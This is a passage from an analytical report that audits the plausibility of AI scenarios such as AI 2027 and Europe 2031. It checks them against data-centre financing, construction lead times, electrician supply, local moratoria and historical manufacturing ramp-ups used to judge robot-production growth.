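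OpenAI passed the central forecast well ahead of time, and Anthropic has done better still. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and will reach $100 billion early in 2027 if it keeps growing at the pace of the past few months. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compares the company with Google, whose revenue rose from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005. Google grew about 2.5-fold a year, similar to Anthropic's recent pace, but Anthropic is growing from a base more than ten times as large. The objection based on past records has therefore failed, at least for revenue up to about $80 billion.

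FutureSearch was also right about the source of the growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to set off the surge. ChatGPT had a similar effect in 2023, when OpenAI's run rate rose more than tenfold, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If the surge from coding agents is similar, the next one may depend on AI taking over large projects or office work outside programming.

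### Who could finance the build-out

Companies pay for data centres long before they earn the money back from customers, so they could run out of money even in a scenario with plausible revenue. Reuters Breakingviews' *AI dreams crash into stark $7 trln reality* (2026) adds up the funds that might be available over roughly five years.

| Source | Amount ($ trillion) |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 5.5 |
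| Investment-grade bonds linked to large cloud companies | 1.0 |
| Private credit and infrastructure funds | 0.7 |
| Securities backed by data-centre assets and mortgages | 0.25 |
| High-yield bonds and leveraged loans | 0.15 |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it buys long-lived assets. The column rounds the total to $7.5 trillion and compares it with $6.6 trillion, the cost of the 110 GW then in planning at the bottom of Jensen Huang's price range. The $0.9 trillion surplus disappears if the five companies spend a sixth of their cash on dividends, share buybacks or anything besides data centres. At the top of Huang's range, the cost is $8.8 trillion, more than all the funds on the list. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, 110 GW costs only $4.5 trillion, so whether the funds are enough depends as much on prices as on lenders.

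JPMorgan expected much less from the companies themselves. ComSoc Techblog cites the bank's November 2025 estimate that the build-out would cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion over five years. Bonds, leveraged loans and securitisations would supply about $1.9 trillion, and private credit and governments would need to fill a gap of $1.4 trillion. By subtraction, the companies would put in about $1.7 trillion to $3.8 trillion of their own cash.

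Recent accounts suggest that the companies have little cash left after capital spending. Fitzgerald finds that this remaining cash, called free cash flow, totalled $62 billion for the four largest spenders in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. If capital spending rises by about another $270 billion in 2027, to $1 trillion, the companies will have to generate far more cash or borrow most of the increase.

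The largest cloud companies are already borrowing faster than the column assumed. According to Reuters, they were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, nearly a third of the column's total for the period to 2030. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

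AI deals are called "circular" mainly because suppliers finance their own customers. Under a 2025 deal, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI put at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems into service. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the cost of the computing equipment, so Nvidia would in effect be financing part of OpenAI's purchase of its chips. OpenAI would still receive real chips and could sell their output, but Nvidia's sales would be weaker evidence of what the final customers were willing to pay.

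AI developers can also sell shares, which the column leaves out. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, less than its current run rate. Payments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so Anthropic can't afford its commitments for long unless revenue keeps growing.

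*AI 2027* passes the financing test. The column's $7.5 trillion averages $1.5 trillion a year, which covers the scenario's $1 trillion in 2027 and, by a smaller margin, the corrected $1.3 trillion.

At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 343 GW that Europe 2031 adds in five years would cost about $14 trillion, nearly twice the column's funds. By the payback test, the full 373 GW would need about $7.6 trillion of revenue a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was approaching a run rate of $200 billion in August 2026, and growth at OpenAI and Anthropic since then suggests about $225 billion. To reach $7.6 trillion by the start of 2031, industry revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold every year.

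*Situational Awareness* projects AI investment of $8 trillion in 2030 alone, more than the column's five-year total. Lenders and shareholders could supply that much only if AI had already become one of the largest sources of income in the world economy.

### Comparison with railways and telecoms

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that investment on this scale has precedents. Private railway investment in Britain from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40 per cent of the country's GDP, an average of 4 per cent a year. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, or about 1 per cent of US GDP a year.

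The four companies' capital spending in 2026 equals a little over 2 per cent of US GDP, already about twice the telecoms share, although some of the money goes to sites abroad. If the US paid for all of it, the corrected $1.3 trillion for 2027 in *AI 2027* would be about 4 per cent of GDP, the same as the British railway average. The $8 trillion in *Situational Awareness* would be about a fifth of US GDP in 2030, far above either precedent.

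Spending a given share of GDP on AI data centres is a heavier burden than spending it on railways, because railways last much longer than chips. Suppose $1 trillion of railway lasts 50 years, with the same 10 per cent return and 60 per cent margin. By the payback formula, it must earn $200 billion of revenue a year, compared with $500 billion for data centres that last five years. Railway traffic could also take a decade to grow, while an AI data centre would need new chips by then. When the railway and telecoms booms ended, investors lost heavily, but the tracks and fibre remained useful for decades. An AI bust would leave buildings and grid connections behind, but the chips, which are the largest part of the cost, would soon be obsolete.

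### Slow revenue or a lending stop

Generative AI revenue is about $225 billion, far below the level needed to pass the payback test. Dean's spending up to the end of 2026 would require almost $700 billion a year in revenue, and that figure rises to $1.2 trillion one year later.

Optimists reply that revenue lags capacity, because a company can't sell a data centre's output before it opens. Some recent evidence supports them. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing it had rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Buyers don't usually pay such a premium when there is a glut. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's sales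 rose 103 per cent in the third quarter, although rent from AI developers probably accounts for part of that. Adding this rent to the developers' own revenue would count the same customers' money twice.

OpenAI's flat revenue is evidence on the other side. Landymore reports that insiders attribute it to customers not increasing their spending and to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, neither of which more data centres would fix.

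How long investors must wait depends mostly on the growth rate. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. If the whole industry grew that fast, its revenue would reach $1.2 trillion in late 2028, roughly a year after the spending it has to justify. If growth fell to 40 per cent a year, the wait would be five years, and the chips bought in 2027 would be nearly worn out by the time revenue caught up.

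Pessimists doubt that lenders would wait that long. ComSoc Techblog cites a warning from the Center for Public Enterprise, a US think tank, that if lending stopped suddenly, data-centre owners without enough income to cover their debts would have to sell assets at the same time, and prices would collapse. Because AI companies finance and rent from one another, one failure could hurt many others.

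A lending stop would hit some companies much harder than others. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Forlini reports that it is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, although it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 per cent on the day news of OpenAI's slowdown spread. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are much safer because their older businesses generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They could pay for most of the chips already on order for 2027 without new loans. A lending stop in 2027 would therefore delay part of the build-out in *AI 2027*, but it would disrupt *Europe 2031* far more, because that scenario needs another four years of heavy investment.

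## Site observation: construction labour, permits and delays

Large data centres take so long to build that most of those opening in 2027 were already under construction in 2026. An auditor can therefore check a scenario's near-term capacity by looking for the construction sites.

### How trackers measure a site

Epoch AI publishes a free database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn of a site from news, company statements or permits, then study satellite images of it. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

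Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from its type, size and fans, and calculate

power of computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI's researchers multiply the result by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the whole site's peak power. They expect four out of five of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building because the researchers had mistaken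 air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after crews finish the roof. In December 2026 its database covered about 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. It misses many sites under 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment for the model to count. The database total is therefore a minimum for world capacity.

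SemiAnalysis sells a rival model that covers more than 5,000 facilities. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how software agents search thousands of local government and utility websites for it. Analysts also order satellite images of particular sites, visit some, and follow builders and protest groups on social media. SemiAnalysis counts construction starts and signed leases too, which come long before a building is finished. A lease shows that a customer has committed money, but the builder may still finish late. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its full method, so outsiders can't examine the model's errors as they can Epoch AI's.

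Satellite images are especially useful for checking company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was still not quite complete in August.

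Images can't show which chips are inside a building or why work has stopped. SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft, wanting to expand more slowly, had frozen several large projects that already had power and approvals. A stalled site is therefore weak evidence of a physical shortage.

### A schedule for one gigawatt

Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, point out that a data centre can open only when its building, power and chips are all ready:

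opening date = latest of (building ready, power available, chips delivered)

Their durations for a conventional 50-megawatt hall give the first five rows below. The clock starts when the developer secures the land.

| Step | Months needed | Earliest start | Month finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–13 | Month 0 | 12.5 |
| Groundworks | 4–6 | After permits | 17.5 |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 | After groundworks | 21 |
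| Mechanical and electrical fit-out | 7–11 | After shell | 30 |
| Commissioning (testing) | 3–8, typically 4.5 | After fit-out | 34.5 |
| Large transformers | 30, sometimes 48 | Month 0 | 30–48 |
| Grid connection, 200 megawatts or more | 55 | Month 0 | 55 |
| Large gas turbines, ordered August 2026 | 53–64 | Month 0 | 53–64 |

The building steps follow one another, but a developer can apply for power and order equipment at the start. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports an average wait of 128 weeks for a power transformer in mid-2025, so one ordered on the first day would arrive just as the fit-out ended. By May 2026 some high-capacity units took four years (pv magazine, 2026), which would delay the hall by 18 months. Large developers avoid this delay by ordering equipment early and storing it. QTS, for example, keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for this purpose.

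Power takes longest. The 55 months is Epoch AI's figure from the engineering estimates, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits for power of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. On-site generation may be no quicker. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova has 116 GW of turbine orders, with deliveries now scheduled for 2031. That backlog exceeds the earlier five-year sales forecast of 100 GW for the three largest makers combined, and new buyers have to wait behind existing orders.

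The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the opening date. For a new site without a grid connection, it is a 55-month wait for power followed by 4.5 months of commissioning, or about five years in total. Final commissioning has to wait for power because engineers run the whole site together and simulate failures, so they need the grid supply, generators and batteries in place. A developer starting in December 2026 would therefore open the first hall around the end of 2031. The building would be ready for testing 25 months before the power arrived, so faster construction wouldn't bring the opening forward.

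If the developer already has power and transformers, permits and construction determine the schedule, and the first hall opens after 34.5 months. A 1 GW campus needs about 17 halls, assuming each hall's 50 megawatts covers only computing equipment. If the last hall starts a year after the first, the campus reaches 1 GW after about 46 months, or 2.8 years after construction begins. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites take one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

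Inexperienced developers often underestimate how long the later steps take. DataOne planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but images from December 2025 showed that half the cooling was incomplete. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the whole job takes 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

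Given these lead times, a scenario's 2027 capacity must come almost entirely from sites visible in 2026, and most of the capacity it adds before 2031 must come from projects that already have a source of power.

### Electricians per gigawatt

Estimates of construction labour vary widely. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean start from the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which had over 5,000 workers, or about 4,200 per gigawatt. They scale this to 417,000 workers for 100 GW. Bontigui and colleagues put Abilene's peak at over 9,000 workers, or 7,500 per gigawatt. The economic consultancy Chmura cites a study that gives a range of only 700 to 2,000 per gigawatt.

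Person-years are easier to apply to a scenario than peak worker numbers because they depend less on how quickly a company builds. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates five person-years per megawatt. Bontigui and colleagues give 12,000 hours per megawatt for the mechanical and electrical fit-out, or six person-years of 2,000 hours each. These totals are close, but the two sources differ widely on electricians. CSIS allows 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, while Bontigui and colleagues put electricians at 30 to 40 per cent of construction hours, which comes to 3,600 to 4,800 hours when applied to the fit-out alone.

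electricians needed = megawatts added in a year × electrician-hours per megawatt / 2,000

The next table applies the range of 1,800 to 4,800 hours to US construction and compares the results with the country's roughly 800,000 electricians.

| Build-out | US additions (GW a year) | Electricians needed | Share of US electricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, in 2027 | 26 | 23,000–62,000 | 3–8% |
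| Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027 | 36 | 33,000–87,000 | 4–11% |
| *Europe 2031*, five-year average | 47 | 42,000–113,000 | 5–14% |
| *Situational Awareness*, 100 GW cluster built in two years | 50 | 45,000–120,000 | 6–15% |

None of these shares is impossible, but the increase is steep. On Goldman Sachs' figures, US data-centre additions would rise from 8.5 GW in 2025 to 36 GW in 2027. That increase would require 25,000 to 67,000 more electricians. The official US forecast is that electrician jobs will grow by 9 per cent over ten years, which amounts to about 14,000 more jobs in two years. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, so few people who start one now will qualify before 2031.

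Most of the extra electricians must therefore come from other work, where demand is also high. Ma (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that US construction needs 456,000 new workers in 2027. Power companies also need electricians to build the plants and lines that data centres depend on. EnergyNow (2026) quotes the same group's chief economist saying that nearly one in five electricians is 55 or older.

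Patel and Dean expect high pay to ease the shortage over the next few years, and data-centre owners can afford it. Bontigui and colleagues put the effective cost of a field electrician at about $63 an hour. Even if every fit-out worker cost that much, the 12,000 hours needed per megawatt would cost about $0.76 million, less than 2 per cent of the $41 million cost of a megawatt of AI campus. The electricians' union, cited in Fortune (2026), puts electrical work at 45 to 70 per cent of construction costs, but that share presumably includes expensive equipment.

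Developers can attract electricians from housing and factories by paying more, as Crusoe did when it raised wages by 30 per cent at Abilene. But training new electricians is slow, and many won't move to a remote site. Bontigui and colleagues expect a shortage of electricians to emerge in 2027 and to be worst in states such as Texas and Ohio. The builders in *AI 2027* could probably find enough workers by outbidding others. The build-out in *Europe 2031* would be harder to staff because it might occupy up to a seventh of US electricians for five years, not counting those needed for new power plants.

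### Building in factories

Developers can also reduce the number of workers they need on site through modular construction, in which a factory assembles and tests units such as a complete electrical room and crews connect them at the site. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving the whole mechanical and electrical fit-out into factories reduces on-site hours by 63 per cent, to 4,500 per megawatt, and licensed-electrician hours by 85 per cent. Construction takes about eight months less. Amazon's version reduces the time to fit out a data hall from up to 15 weeks to two or three.

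These savings will take time to spread. The same analysts expect modular construction to reach a little over 30 per cent of operating capacity by the end of 2028, counting sites that use it only in part. If 30 per cent of new capacity used the full method, demand for electricians on site would fall by about a quarter. That is a considerable saving, but the growth planned for 2027 is much larger.

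Factories also have backlogs, and Vertiv, a large supplier, takes over 12 months to deliver its modular systems. Very wide loads need route-by-route approval. Some operators complain that modules have been unreliable and needed repairs on site. Most commissioning must still happen at the data centre.

### How much will open in 2027

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis expected far more capacity to open in 2027 than the technology investor Brad Gerstner did. The forecasts in the next table cover different places and periods.

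| Forecaster | Date | Coverage | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US, all data centres | 36 GW in 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | World | 43–50 GW in 2027 |
| Gerstner | Autumn 2026 | World | about 25 GW in 2027 |
| TechInsights | April 2026 | World | over 100 GW in five years |

Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50 per cent over the next two years. This looks pessimistic beside the historical rate of 72 per cent for projects due within a year. The bank's yearly figures probably include this discount already, so halving its 36 GW to 18 GW would count the delays twice. For 2026 it gives 13.6 GW, almost exactly the sum of the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter and the 11.5 GW it expects in the rest of the year after allowing for delays.

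On this reading, Goldman Sachs's forecast largely agrees with SemiAnalysis's. Subtracting 36 GW for the US from 43 to 50 GW worldwide leaves 7 to 14 GW for other countries. Goldman Sachs uses schedules from a different data company, Aterio, so the agreement gives SemiAnalysis's forecast some independent support.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defends the higher forecast with evidence from construction sites. By its account, Gerstner called his lower figure a "hunch". Of about 60 GW under construction, the authors count over 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027 and mostly more than half finished. SemiAnalysis sells this data, which a fast build-out makes more valuable, but anyone with recent images can check many of the sites.

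If all 40 campuses finish on time, Gerstner's figure of 25 GW implies that several hundred other sites will add almost nothing. If only 72 per cent of the campuses' capacity is finished on time, they supply about 17 GW, and SemiAnalysis's forecast requires another 26 to 33 GW from other sites. Gerstner's figure therefore looks too low, while SemiAnalysis's requires many less visible projects to go well. SemiAnalysis's forecast would also require US additions to grow 2.7-fold in one year on Goldman Sachs' figures, after growing 1.6-fold in 2026. The most likely result is between 35 and 45 GW.

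TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is more cautious, forecasting an average of a little over 20 GW a year over five years. But that average is weak evidence about 2027 in particular, and the 60 GW already under construction is more than half of the forecast's five-year total.

*AI 2027* needs 33 GW of new AI capacity worldwide in 2027, which is 66 to 77 per cent of SemiAnalysis's forecast. If Gerstner is right and AI gets four-fifths of the total, only 20 GW would be added by the end of the year, and the remaining 13 GW would take about eight more months at the same pace.

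The research firm Sightline Climate claims that half of the data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. TechSpot reports at least 16 GW of US projects due in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the remaining 11 GW as a worldwide figure, so the two outlets seem to disagree about whether the data covers the US or the world. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the US, and that many of the missing projects were never realistic.

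Announced totals are a poor starting point for a forecast because developers often apply at several sites and build only at the best one. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which uses weekly satellite monitoring, found that developers had said nearly 600 US projects, totalling over 30 GW, would open in 2026, but that only about 200, totalling around 10 GW, were likely to. A forecast that counted only the likely projects would not change if the other two-thirds of the announced capacity missed its date.

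### Local opposition and moratoria

Data centres have become unpopular in many places because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity prices. Knuhtsen and colleagues count at least 12 US states where legislators had filed bills by April 2026 to temporarily ban new data centre construction. At least four Indiana counties had enacted such a ban, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide one.

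The effect on near-term totals has been very small. According to the same count, the four Indiana counties had no data centres, only early-stage proposals, and Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned. SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecasts for North America by less than 5 per cent over six months while these disputes were in the news. The forecasts come from a firm whose clients want reliable growth forecasts, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. But the small change fits the lead times above, since a ban on new permits can't stop construction that has already been permitted.

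Opposition can still delay a large project for years. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to start operating a campus in New Mexico at the end of 2026, powered by on-site gas turbines. The state postponed its decision on their air permits and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle then switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these needed gas from the same unbuilt pipeline, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to first receive power in 2029.

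Power lines are more vulnerable than data centres to local opposition because they cross so many properties. Bye, in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, describes a line between Kansas and Indiana that has stalled for over a decade because of holdouts among 1,700 landowners. Opposition to a line can block a data centre even if the data centre's own town fully supports it.

Moratoria could matter more for scenarios that run into the 2030s. Getting from buying land to opening a data centre can take more than four years, so a project blocked in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2030 or 2031. For now, a developer who loses one site can often move to another county or state. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for over 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand, though most of those projects will never be built. Moratoria would start to limit total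 capacity if they spread to places with both spare power and advanced projects, such as Texas, and that would threaten *Europe 2031* much more than *AI 2027*.

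## Historical ramp-ups: robots and factories in industrial-explosion scenarios

The data-centre build-outs depend on electricians, machinists and factory workers who take years to train. In an industrial explosion, robots do this work and build more robots, so the supply of labour grows along with the factories. An auditor can test such a scenario by comparing the growth it needs with the growth manufacturers have achieved.

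### Why robots would speed up growth

In today's economy, extra machines bring diminishing returns because people have to install, run and repair them, and the number of people barely grows. If robots could do all those jobs, the supply of labour could grow along with the stock of machines. Output, including the output of new machines, would then be roughly proportional to that stock, so growth would be exponential.

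Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Forethought estimates that this could roughly double each worker's output and triple the productivity of firms. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double output again, for a total gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to multiply. In the third, microscopic machines build things atom by atom and double in number in days or weeks. Forethought bases that speed on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

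In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd explains why demand for robots might be so large. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000, but manufacturing costs often fall by around 20 per cent each time output doubles. At that rate, a robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings. Todd expects running one to eventually cost less than $1 an hour, and thinks buyers could want a billion robots a year.

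In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the US and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI acts as central planner and governments waive the usual regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs build factories following the AI's detailed instructions. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and more zones open around the world.

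### How fast factories could copy themselves

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time from US manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to make this capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

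This division leaves out compounding, which speeds growth up, and construction time, which slows it down. Let k be the value of new capital that each dollar of working capital produces in a year, and τ the construction time in years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ)

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The next table applies the formula to nine months and two years.

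| New capital per dollar of capital a year | No delay | Nine months to build | Two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.48 (US manufacturing, 2022) | 17 months | 23 months | 30 months |
| $0.96 (twice as productive) | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| $1.93 (four times as productive) | 4 months | 9 months | 14 months |

A one-year doubling time therefore needs capital to be about 2.4 times as productive as today if factories take nine months to build, and almost six times as productive if they take two years. The formula leaves out wear, which would slow growth, and the possibility that AI helps build factories faster.

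Construction speed could also decide which country leads. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that an authoritarian state loses the race to AGI but wins the industrial race. If capital were twice as productive as it is today, a country that builds factories in nine months would expand its industry about 21-fold in five years, while one that takes two years would expand about eightfold.

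Forethought's other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover its $100,000 cost in five months. Forethought lengthens this considerably to allow for the cost of building factories quickly, and gives the method less weight. Another weakness is that tens of millions of robots would make workers less scarce and push wages down, so each new robot would take longer to earn back its cost.

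Kokotajlo and colleagues instead compare a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs well under a million tons and produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so they suggest that a robot economy could reproduce itself in less than a year. But most of a car's weight reaches the assembly plant as finished parts, sheet steel and batteries, so the comparison leaves out the mines, mills and suppliers that a robot economy would also have to reproduce.

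Binder's input-output tables do include those industries, which makes them better evidence for a doubling time of about a year. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought interview by Fin Moorhouse (2026), Binder argues that the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A forum user who reposted the interview commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder assumes robots that can do every job.

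### Robots in use and robots made

The stock of existing robots is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, a rate that would double the stock in eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000, so they must have retired roughly 190,000 older ones. Most of these machines are mechanical arms that do one job in one place.

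Growth rates differ greatly between types of robot, as Denain and Rivière's estimates show.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and they have few practical uses. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because companies already use them for inspection and security. Fortune (2026) reports that China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025 and that its government warned of a possible bubble. Many of that year's orders, worth about $295 million, came from state-owned companies. Still, demand has continued to beat forecasts. Morgan Stanley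 has doubled its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments twice in 2026, according to the newsletter Robotics Insider.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months, manufacturers will have made about 100,000 by early 2027. Growing from there to a billion takes

log₂ (1,000,000,000 / 100,000) = 13.3 doublings.

The next table starts in January 2027. Its last column includes replacements for worn-out robots, using Todd's assumption that a robot lasts three years.

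| Doubling time | Years needed | Date reached | Robots made in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 26.6 | 2053 | 450 million |
| One year | 13.3 | 2040 | 570 million |
| Six months | 6.6 | 2033 | 760 million |

A constant doubling time may be too pessimistic, because costs fall as output grows. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the stock doubles in one year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, there would be a billion robots after 5.7 years, instead of 13.3 years with a constant one-year doubling time. But under this rule the number would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then, and we can't tell from the learning curve at what point.

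The parts are harder to supply than the raw metal. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's current output of each part would be enough for if all of it went to humanoids. The table compares those figures with the 570 million robots made in the final year of the one-year case.

| Part | Humanoids a year at current output | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 1,140-fold |
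| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 1,140-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 570-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 460-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 380-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 125-fold |

A reducer is a precision gearbox that slows a motor's rotation and increases its turning force so that it can move a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and more if it has dexterous hands. Reducer output would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to rise 1,140-fold in 13.3 years. In the six-month case, it would have to triple every year for more than six years. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Even if all that growth came in three years, output would barely triple each year at the top of the range, and the six-month case needs that pace for twice as long.

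Metals, bearings and batteries look easier. At Todd's 80 kilograms each, the year's 570 million robots would weigh 46 million tonnes, about a third as much as the cars the world makes in a year. If each robot had 50 bearings, they would need 29 billion, similar to current annual world output. Running a robot for eight hours at Todd's 0.3 kilowatts would take a 2.4 kilowatt-hour battery, so the year's robots would need battery capacity equal to about 70 per cent of today's annual production. Manufacturers could probably expand that much by 2040. However, the total weight does not show whether there would be enough of the scarcer materials, such as the rare earths in motor magnets.

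A billion robots working day and night at 0.3 kilowatts each would also draw 300 GW, not counting the power used by the data centres that control them. That is over three-fifths of average US electricity output.

### Measured ramp-ups

The next table gives rounded yearly output for some of the fastest large expansions on record. When growth is steady, yearly output and the number in use take the same time to double, so these doubling times can be compared with those for robots.

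| Product | Period | Yearly output, start to end | Growth a year | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | 1900–1910 | 4,000 to 180,000 | 1.5× | 22 months | 5.4 |
| US cars | 1910–1920 | 180,000 to 1.9 million | 1.3× | 35 months | 3.4 |
| US military aircraft | 1940–1944 | 6,000 to 96,000 | 2.0× | 12 months | 4.0 |
| US merchant ships | 1941–1943 | 1.1 to 19 million deadweight tons | 4.2× | 6 months | 4.1 |
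| Smartphones, world | 2009–2013 | 170 to 970 million | 1.5× | 19 months | 2.5 |
| Electric cars, world | 2020–2024 | 3 to 17 million | 1.5× | 19 months | 2.5 |
| Solar panels installed, world | 2000–2024 | 0.3 to 600 GW | 1.4× | 26 months | 11.0 |

US car output grew 45-fold in its first decade and about tenfold in the next, even though Ford introduced the moving assembly line in that second decade. A growth rate for humanoid robots measured between a few hundred and 16,000 units is therefore a poor guide to the growth rate at 16 million.

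None of these expansions combined a doubling time of a year or less with more than about four doublings. Reaching a billion robots would take 13.3 doublings. Solar power came closest to that, with 11 doublings in 24 years. A two-year doubling time for robots would therefore be close to the fastest growth recorded at a comparable scale and duration, and a one-year doubling time would be about twice as fast.

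Denain and Rivière study how fast production grows when demand suddenly jumps. US fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. US tank production went from growing 2.6-fold a year to 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, the fastest in their set. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US and European artillery-shell production went from flat to growing 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the jump in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

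They then imagine robots becoming able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Applying the historical speed-ups gives 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. A separate estimate, based on factory construction and reducer supply, is lower. By that estimate, 1.5 million to 3 million is clearly achievable, 5 million to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The lower range is the better guide for an audit because it is based on particular parts and factories, although it assumes ordinary human managers run the expansion.

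### Converted factories

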